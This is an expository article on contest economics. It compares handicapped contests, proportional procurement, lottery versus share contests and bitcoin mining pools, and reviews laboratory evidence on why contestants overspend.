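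The best handicap depends on what the organiser wants. A company that will use only the winning design cares about the winner's effort, not the total. Fu and Wu find that such a company should let only the two strongest contestants compete and handicap the favourite only partly. If those two value the prize at 120 and 100, the favourite's chance of winning should fall from 54.5 to 52.3 per cent. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies contestants who don't know the prize's value at first. Offsetting the inequality and giving both sides the same information maximises their expected total effort, but other aims can call for a different contest.

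A handicap can also widen payoff gaps. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) show that if the rule may treat two contestants differently, any pair of payoffs that sums to less than the prize can arise in equilibrium, even when both contestants value the prize equally.

A contestant can make it harder for a rival to take part. Díaz-García and colleagues consider a coordinator who competes through two subordinates and decides how much to tell each of them the prize is worth. Suppose the coordinator and an outside rival both value the prize at 100, and the subordinates' unit costs are 1 and 4. If both subordinates hear the true value, the rival drops out when its own unit cost is 5 or more. If the low-cost subordinate hears 75 and the high-cost one, who would otherwise do little, hears 150, the rival drops out at 4 or more.

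### Dividing a job among unequal suppliers

Some buyers spread work over several suppliers. A blockchain needs many independent operators, and any buyer who relies on a single supplier risks a breakdown or a monopoly price. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) works out what this costs under a proportional rule. The buyer sets a budget, then divides both the job and the budget in proportion to the suppliers' bids. Every supplier also pays its bid to the buyer. Each supplier competes for the margin it would earn by doing the whole job, which is the budget minus its cost.

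Suppose the whole job would cost one supplier 60 and the other 80.

| Budget | Cheaper supplier's share of the work | Cost of doing the job | Cheaper supplier's payoff | Dearer supplier's payoff | Buyer pays, after bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75% | 65.0 | 16.9 | 0.6 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 66.7% | 66.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 86.7 |
| 200 | 53.8% | 69.2 | 40.6 | 25.6 | 135.4 |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 69.9 | 240.1 | 225.1 | 535.1 |

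A larger budget divides the work more equally, but it also raises the cost of the work and especially what the buyer pays. Garimidi and colleagues prove that the work costs at most (γ + 3) / 4 times the minimum, where γ is the budget divided by the lowest cost. If two suppliers have costs of 60 and 80, a budget of 100 gives a limit of 70, close to the actual cost of 66.7. A budget of 1,000 gives a limit of 295, which is uninformative because the work can't cost more than 80.

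The cube rule applies to margins here, so a small difference in cost can produce a large ratio between payoffs. If the suppliers' costs are 60 and 62 and the budget is 64, their margins are 4 and 2, and the ratio of their payoffs is again 8 to 1, although the payoffs are only about 1.8 and 0.2.

Suppliers can also lose money, which Garimidi and colleagues consider a serious drawback. With a budget of 100, the equilibrium bids are 8.9 and 4.4. If the higher-cost supplier misjudged the contest and bid 60, the lower-cost supplier would lose 3.7.

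### Several battles for one prize

Two firms may compete on several features of a product at once, with the prize depending on their overall record. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* models each feature as a separate Tullock contest, and its formulas show how an advantage builds up. For example, the prize might be 100 and the rival's unit cost 1.2 times the favourite's, with r = 1.

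| | One battle | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite's chance of the prize | 54.5% | 56.8% |
| Each side's spending | 24.8 | 36.9 |
| Favourite's payoff | 29.8 | 19.9 |
| Rival's payoff | 20.7 | 6.3 |

The favourite wins only slightly more often, but both sides spend about 50% more, and the ratio of the favourite's payoff to the rival's rises from 1.4 to 3.2. The rival's payoff reaches zero when its unit cost is about 1.55 times the favourite's. Above that cost ratio, no equilibrium in fixed efforts exists, whereas a single proportional contest always has one. With three battles, r must be 1/2 or less to guarantee such an equilibrium at every cost ratio and under every prize rule that treats the firms alike.

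The paper also identifies the prize rules that produce the most effort. If the organiser must treat the firms alike, the best rule divides the prize equally unless one firm wins by a large enough margin, so a firm that loses narrowly still gets an equal share. If the organiser may favour one firm, the best rule credits the weaker firm with some wins in advance. In a contest with seven battles where the favourite wins each battle 65 per cent of the time, this means the favourite needs five wins and the rival needs three. Treating the firms alike would produce 28 per cent less effort.

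That loss occurs only when the firms' unit costs are extremely unequal. The seven-battle results assume that r is at most 1/7, and at r = 1/7 a firm wins 65 per cent of battles only if its rival's unit cost is about 76 times its own. With an odd number of battles and exponents this low, equal treatment causes no such loss as long as one firm's unit cost is no more than about seven times the other's.

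## A chance of the whole prize or a certain share of it

Suppose two firms each spend 25 on a prize of 100, which is the equilibrium effort at r = 1. In a share contest, each firm receives 50 and has a payoff of 25. In a lottery contest, one firm wins the whole prize and has a payoff of 75, while the other has a payoff of −25. The average payoff is 25 in both contests, but in the lottery the winner's payoff is 100 higher than the loser's even though both spent the same amount.

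Both firms pay for their effort and only one collects the prize, so

Winner's lead = V − (winner's effort − loser's effort)

When one contestant takes the whole prize, a small difference in effort barely changes the winner's lead in payoff. If A spends 26 and B spends 25 competing for a prize of 100, A has a 51 per cent chance of finishing 99 ahead and a 49 per cent chance of finishing 101 behind. In a share contest with the same efforts, A would finish 0.96 ahead for certain.

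The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. For a contestant who wins a lottery with probability p, it is

Standard deviation of payoff = V × √(p(1 − p))

With even chances and a prize of 100, the standard deviation of a firm's payoff from one lottery is 50, however much the firms spend. Luck matters less to firms that compete often. Over 100 such lotteries, the standard deviation of a firm's average payoff per contest is only 5. But luck can outweigh a small advantage for a very long time. If firm A spends 26 and its rival spends 25, they would have to meet about 10,800 times before A's expected lead in total payoff was as large as one standard deviation of that lead.

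### What risk aversion changes

Risk-averse contestants value an uncertain payoff at less than its average. In a share contest, the efforts determine everyone's payoff, so attitudes to risk don't affect the equilibrium. In a lottery contest they do, but theorists disagree about whether risk aversion always reduces spending. *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014) cites two papers in which risk-averse contestants spend less and two in which they may spend less or more.

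A short calculation shows how both answers can be right. Let u(z) be the value a contestant places on a payoff of z, and let u′(z) be the value of one more unit of money at that point. With effort x, the contestant gets V − x after winning and −x after losing. More effort raises the chance of winning, but the contestant has to pay for it in both cases. For two identical contestants, the gain from a little more effort equals its cost when

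x = (V / 4) × (M / E)

Here M is the average of u′ over the whole range from losing to winning, and E is the average of u′ at the two ends of that range. An extra unit is always worth the same to a risk-neutral contestant, so M equals E and effort is V/4.

M also equals E if the value of an extra unit falls at a steady rate as contestants get richer, so these contestants spend V/4 even though they dislike risk. Economists more often assume that this value falls quickly at first and then levels off, which makes M smaller than E and puts effort below V/4. If the value fell slowly at first and quickly later, effort would be above V/4.

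The next table uses a common risk-averse utility function, u(z) = −e^(−αz), with α at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and a prize of 100. The third column gives the certain sum, net of effort, that a contestant would accept in place of the lottery.

| Value placed on an even chance of 100 | Effort of each in the lottery | Worth of the lottery to each | Worth of the share contest to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (risk-neutral) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
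| 38 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 25 |
| 28 | 19.0 | 9.3 | 25 |
| 14 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 25 |

The risk-averse contestants in the table all prefer the share contest, even though they spend more in it.

### Bitcoin miners and their pools

Bitcoin mining is a lottery contest. Miners use computing power to guess the solution to a puzzle, and the first to solve it adds a block of transactions to the record and collects newly issued coins plus fees. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* gives this as a leading example of a modern Tullock contest and suggests that such contests probably have hundreds of thousands of participants.

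The network adds a block about every ten minutes, or roughly 52,560 a year. The table shows what this means for solo miners of different sizes.

| Part of the network's computing power | Expected blocks a year | Standard deviation, as a percentage of the expected number | Chance of no block in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.05 | 436% | 95% |
| One ten-thousandth | 5.3 | 44% | 0.5% |
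| 1 per cent | 526 | 4.4% | Almost 0 |
| 10 per cent | 5,256 | 1.4% | Almost 0 |

The smallest miner in the table would wait 19 years for a block, on average, while paying for electricity. Miners avoid this by joining a pool, whose members divide whatever any of them wins in proportion to the computing power they contribute. The organiser can measure contributions by counting guesses that come close to solving the puzzle, because a member with twice the computing power produces about twice as many.

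Suppose a miner with computing power c joins a pool with total power P, and the whole network has power N. Then

Miner's expected part of all rewards = (c / P) × (P / N) = c / N

A larger pool wins proportionally more often but gives each miner a proportionally smaller share, so joining one makes a miner's reward much steadier without changing its average, apart from any fee the organiser charges. If a miner with a millionth of the network's computing power joins a pool with a tenth of it, they collect a hundred-thousandth of the pool's rewards. The standard deviation of their yearly number of coins falls from 436 per cent of the average to 1.4 per cent.

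Pooling is purely insurance here because r = 1. If the exponent were 2, two of three equal miners could raise their combined chance of winning from 66.7 to 80 per cent by merging, so they would want to merge even if they didn't mind risk. It also matters that the pool divides rewards in proportion to contributions, because if members split them equally, each would gain by contributing very little.

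Based on the calculation in the previous table, pools might lead risk-averse miners to buy more computing power, because the risk no longer discourages them. In most laboratory experiments, however, people spend more in lotteries than in share contests.

### The same people in both contests

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 students at Purdue University play a lottery contest, a share contest and a contest that the best performer won outright. Each student played 20 rounds of each, against a new random opponent every time. The prize was 100, and the students had 100 to spend in every round.

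The experiment differed from the basic contest in two ways. First, costs were quadratic. An effort of e cost e²/100, so an effort of 20 cost 4 and an effort of 40 cost 16. Second, a computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to get their performance, which replaced effort in the formula. The random number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half. Without this noise, the contest for the best performer would have had no equilibrium in fixed efforts.

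With quadratic costs and no noise, the equilibrium effort in the lottery and the share contest would have been 35.4. Noise lowers it slightly, to 34.6 or 31.1.

| | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted payoff | Average payoff | Standard deviation of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, low noise | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Share contest, low noise | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 16.5 |
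| Lottery, high noise | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 | 49.5 |
| Share contest, high noise | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 27.2 |

Students spent too much in every row, but they spent more in the lotteries than in the share contests. The difference was statistically significant at both levels of noise. Because costs rose with the square of effort, the waste was greater than the effort figures suggest. In the low-noise lottery, average effort was 48 per cent above the prediction, but the average cost of effort was 30.3, two and a half times the predicted 12.0.

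The lotteries and share contests differed far more in the spread of payoffs than in effort. In the lotteries the standard deviation of payoffs was almost exactly 50, which an even chance of winning 100 produces by itself. In the share contests it was 16.5 with low noise and rose to 27.2 with high noise, because a bad random number reduced a student's share. Average payoffs were higher in the share contests, although the high-noise difference of 3.1 wasn't statistically significant.

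In the contest for the best performer, average effort was 62.4 with low noise, where the prediction was 70.7, and 51.2 with high noise, where the prediction was 50.0. So students overspent in the contests with low predictions but not in the one with high predictions. Cason and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that students were drawn towards 50, the middle of the permitted range.

Students who put in more effort in the lottery also tended to put in more in the share contest. The correlation between a student's average effort in the two contests was 0.45, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

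### When large efforts cost more

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared lotteries with share contests, this time without noise. Students at the University of East Anglia competed in groups of four for a prize of 80 in each of 30 rounds, with new groups each time. In half the sessions an effort of e cost e, and in the other half it cost e²/30, a convex cost, meaning each unit costs more than the last. They chose these costs so that the equilibrium effort was 15 in all four combinations of prize rule and cost. Thirty-six people played each combination.

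| | Average effort | Standard deviation of effort | Average cost of effort | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, linear cost | 26.2 | 24.1 | 26.2 | 20 |
| Share contest, linear cost | 23.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 20 |
| Lottery, convex cost | 29.0 | 18.6 | 39.4 | 20 |
| Share contest, convex cost | 17.7 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 20 |

People made money on average only in the last version. Sharing the prize lowered effort by about 11 when costs were convex, a statistically significant drop. With linear costs, the effect was only 1.4 in the first half of the experiment and 5.0 in the second, and it wasn't significant at the 5 per cent level.

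The convex cost tested whether people overspend because they lose so little by doing it. If the other three each spend 15, a contestant who overspends by choosing 25 instead of 15 loses only 1.4 in expected payoff with linear costs, but 4.8 with the convex cost. The larger loss made people more careful in the share contest, where they could see it in their results. In the lottery, where the result of any one round was mostly luck, average effort didn't fall.

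The convex cost affected small efforts too. In the lottery with linear costs, eight of the 36 people usually spent less than 1, effectively staying out. The convex cost made an effort of 5 cost less than 1 and guaranteed a loss for any effort above 49. Most people then settled between 20 and 30. The convex cost discouraged very high efforts but drew in some people who would otherwise have given up, which may be why average effort didn't fall.

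### What contestants can see

Feedback has opposite effects in share contests and lotteries. Besides the share contests described earlier, Fallucchi and colleagues ran lotteries for the same prize of 1,000, with the same equilibrium total effort of 667. The figures are for the last 30 rounds.

| | Average total effort | Contests in which effort exceeded the prize | Students who would have earned more by spending nothing |
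|---|---|---|---|
| Share contest, own results only | 657 | 6% | 0% |
| Share contest, everyone's results | 794 | 23% | 12% |
| Lottery, own results only | 1,110 | 59% | 70% |
| Lottery, everyone's results | 752 | 26% | 27% |

In a share contest, players can work out what their rivals spent from their own result. Someone who spends 300 and receives 300 of a prize of 1,000 knows that total spending was 1,000, so the rivals spent 700. That is enough to find a best reply. In a lottery, players who see only their own results learn only whether they won, which is consistent with almost any spending by the others. Most lottery players with only this information kept losing money for 60 rounds.

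With full information, the lottery players could move towards their best reply, and their spending fell. They could also copy the winner, which pushes spending up because winners tend to have spent more than average. If three players spend 10, 20 and 60, their average is 30, but the winner's expected spending is 45.6. In practice, the move towards the best reply had the stronger effect.

When all participants saw all the information, spending did not differ significantly between the lotteries and the share contests. The gap between the two therefore depends on what people can learn from the results and whether they have enough rounds to learn it, rather than being a fixed feature of how they respond to chance.

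Players don't necessarily choose to show rivals their spending. In a follow-up lottery, each student could buy public tokens, which rivals saw, or private tokens with the same price and chance of winning. In the second half, students made 88 per cent of their purchases privately, and total spending averaged 1,196.

### Contrary evidence from teams

*Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) found slightly higher spending in share contests than in lotteries. The 222 participants played online in late 2023 in teams of three, each competing with one other team for a prize of 3,000. Without any further intervention, teams spent 1,466 on average in the share contest and 1,371 in the lottery. Most of the difference came from the first five of the 20 rounds.

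This is fairly weak evidence against the other experiments. Only eight pairs of teams played each of these two versions, and spending varied so much that a difference of 95 is small by comparison. Team members, unlike individual contestants, also have a reason to let their teammates pay, because each member bears the full cost of their own tokens but receives only a third of the team's winnings. The equilibrium is therefore 250 for the whole team. Even a team that acted as one player would have spent only 750.

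In two other versions, Sylwestrzak put a default of one token in the box where people entered their choice. With the default, average team spending was 1,176 in the share contest and 1,681 in the lottery. This near-zero default went with lower spending when the teams divided the prize and higher spending when one team took it all.

### Who takes part

The way a contest awards its prize can also affect who enters. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) compared a share contest with a tournament that gave the whole prize to the best performer. More people entered the share contest, and their total achievement was higher. Weaker entrants were less discouraged by stronger ones, who performed as well as they did in the tournament.

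In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the contest that awarded the prize to the best performer produced the most effort. Everyone had to take part, and nobody had an advantage in ability. An organiser who wants more total effort may therefore do better with a share contest when weak competitors can stay away, and with a single prize when equally able competitors have to take part.

### How common overspending is

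Fallucchi and colleagues collected results from 23 versions of the lottery contest in earlier experiments. Average spending was above the equilibrium in 20 of them, and ranged from 68 to 329 per cent of it across all 23. The three exceptions were the only versions in which the equilibrium effort was more than half of the money each person could spend.

Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, analysed 39 results from 30 studies. They measured overspending as a percentage of the equilibrium effort and found several patterns:

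- Each additional contestant went with about 21 percentage points more overspending.
- Overspending was about 45 points higher when people played only once than when they played repeatedly against changing opponents.
- Overspending first rose and then fell with the money available to each person. By their estimates, it peaked when people had about 1.4 times the value of the prize.

They interpret the difference between single and repeated play as a sign of inexperience. In their account, a larger budget leaves more room for mistakes, but a very large one makes people feel rich and care less about the prize.

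They also found less overspending in countries with more ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, but the data came from only five countries, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this finding. Their analysis also gives every result equal weight, regardless of how many people took part, because the data lacked the information needed to weight them differently.

### Why people spend too much

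Risk aversion doesn't explain the overspending. More than 60 per cent of the students in the 2020 experiment made cautious choices in a separate task, and in the lottery those students spent 5.7 less than the others. They also spent 3.2 less in the share contest, where noise created some risk too, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. If most people are cautious and caution lowers effort, the overspending is harder to explain than a comparison with risk-neutral contestants suggests.

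Some people simply enjoy winning. To measure this, Cason and colleagues had the students compete for a prize of zero. Nearly 60 per cent spent something, although all they could gain was the news that they had won. The 15 who spent the most in this contest also spent about 9 more than the others in the contests for real money. A share contest has no single winner, so this motive could help explain why people spend less in that format.

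But a taste for winning accounts for only part of the excess. The 42 per cent of students who spent nothing on a prize worth nothing spent only 3.7 less than average in the lotteries, so their effort was still well above the equilibrium.

Spite, or a wish to finish ahead of others, would also raise spending. Fallucchi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Herrmann and Orzen in which people acted as if they gained something extra from earning more than their opponent. Cason and colleagues found no link between effort and how students divided money between themselves and a stranger.

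A comparison across group sizes suggests that neither motive is a complete explanation. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, listed by Fallucchi and colleagues, groups of two, four and nine competed for a prize of 1,000. The observed efforts below are calculated from the percentages in that list.

| Contestants | Equilibrium effort | Observed effort | Excess | Effort if everyone cared only about finishing ahead |
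|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 500 |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 61% | 250 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 229% | 111 |

Contestants who care only about finishing ahead spend V/n each, so with nine contestants even extreme spite would raise equilibrium effort by only about an eighth. A fixed pleasure from winning has the same effect as a larger prize and would raise effort by the same percentage regardless of the number of contestants. But to fit the table, this pleasure would have to be worth 300 with two contestants and about 2,290 with nine.

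Observed effort hardly changed with the number of rivals, and the nine contestants together spent nearly three times the value of the prize. The simplest explanation is that people didn't realise how much less they should spend as rivals joined.

Mistakes tend to raise average spending because people can usually spend further above the equilibrium than below it. Someone who chose at random between 0 and 100 would spend 50 on average, twice the equilibrium effort in a two-person contest for a prize of 100. This fits the three exceptions in the earlier experiments, where there was more room below the equilibrium and people spent too little.

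Payoffs also change little near the equilibrium. If B spends 25, A loses 2.5 by spending 15 instead of 25, and 1.7 by spending 35. Both losses are small, so people have little reason to correct either error, especially overspending.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this account with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it reduces their payoff. On a scale from 0 (no better than assuming random choices) to 1 (the best possible fit), the model scored 0.96 for the share contest with convex costs, 0.71 for the share contest with linear costs, and about 0.5 for the two lotteries. The model therefore describes behaviour in share contests well but leaves much of the behaviour in lotteries unexplained.

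Some of the rest may arise because people find lotteries hard to understand. In *That's the ticket*, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the usual laboratory contest with one presented as an ordinary raffle. The rules of chance were the same, but people spent less at first in the raffle and moved towards their best replies faster. Love of winning alone wouldn't produce that difference, since both versions had a winner.

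Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, add slow learning to the list of explanations, along with impulsiveness and differences in cognitive ability. A player can spend far too much and still make a large profit by winning, or spend a sensible amount and lose it, so the average payoff can take many rounds to become clear. This fits the lottery players who saw only their own results and never cut back.

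Overconfidence could have a similar effect. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that overconfident players can together spend more than the prize is worth, and that more overconfidence brings in more entrants. Their result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much of the overspending in experiments comes from overconfidence.

An experiment suggests that overspending also depends on how losers feel about the winner. In *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026) studied three-player lotteries in which two players had more at stake than the third. Losers' payoffs depended on who won in one version but not in the other. A firm that loses a licence, for example, might rather see it go to a supplier than to a direct competitor. The researchers chose the payoffs so that both versions had the same equilibrium.

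Total spending was above the equilibrium when losers had no stake in who won, but not significantly different from it when they did. When losers had a stake, the players with more at stake spent close to the predicted amount, while the player with less at stake spent more than predicted in both versions. Enjoyment of winning that was equally strong in both versions would have raised everyone's spending in both, so it can't be the whole explanation here either.
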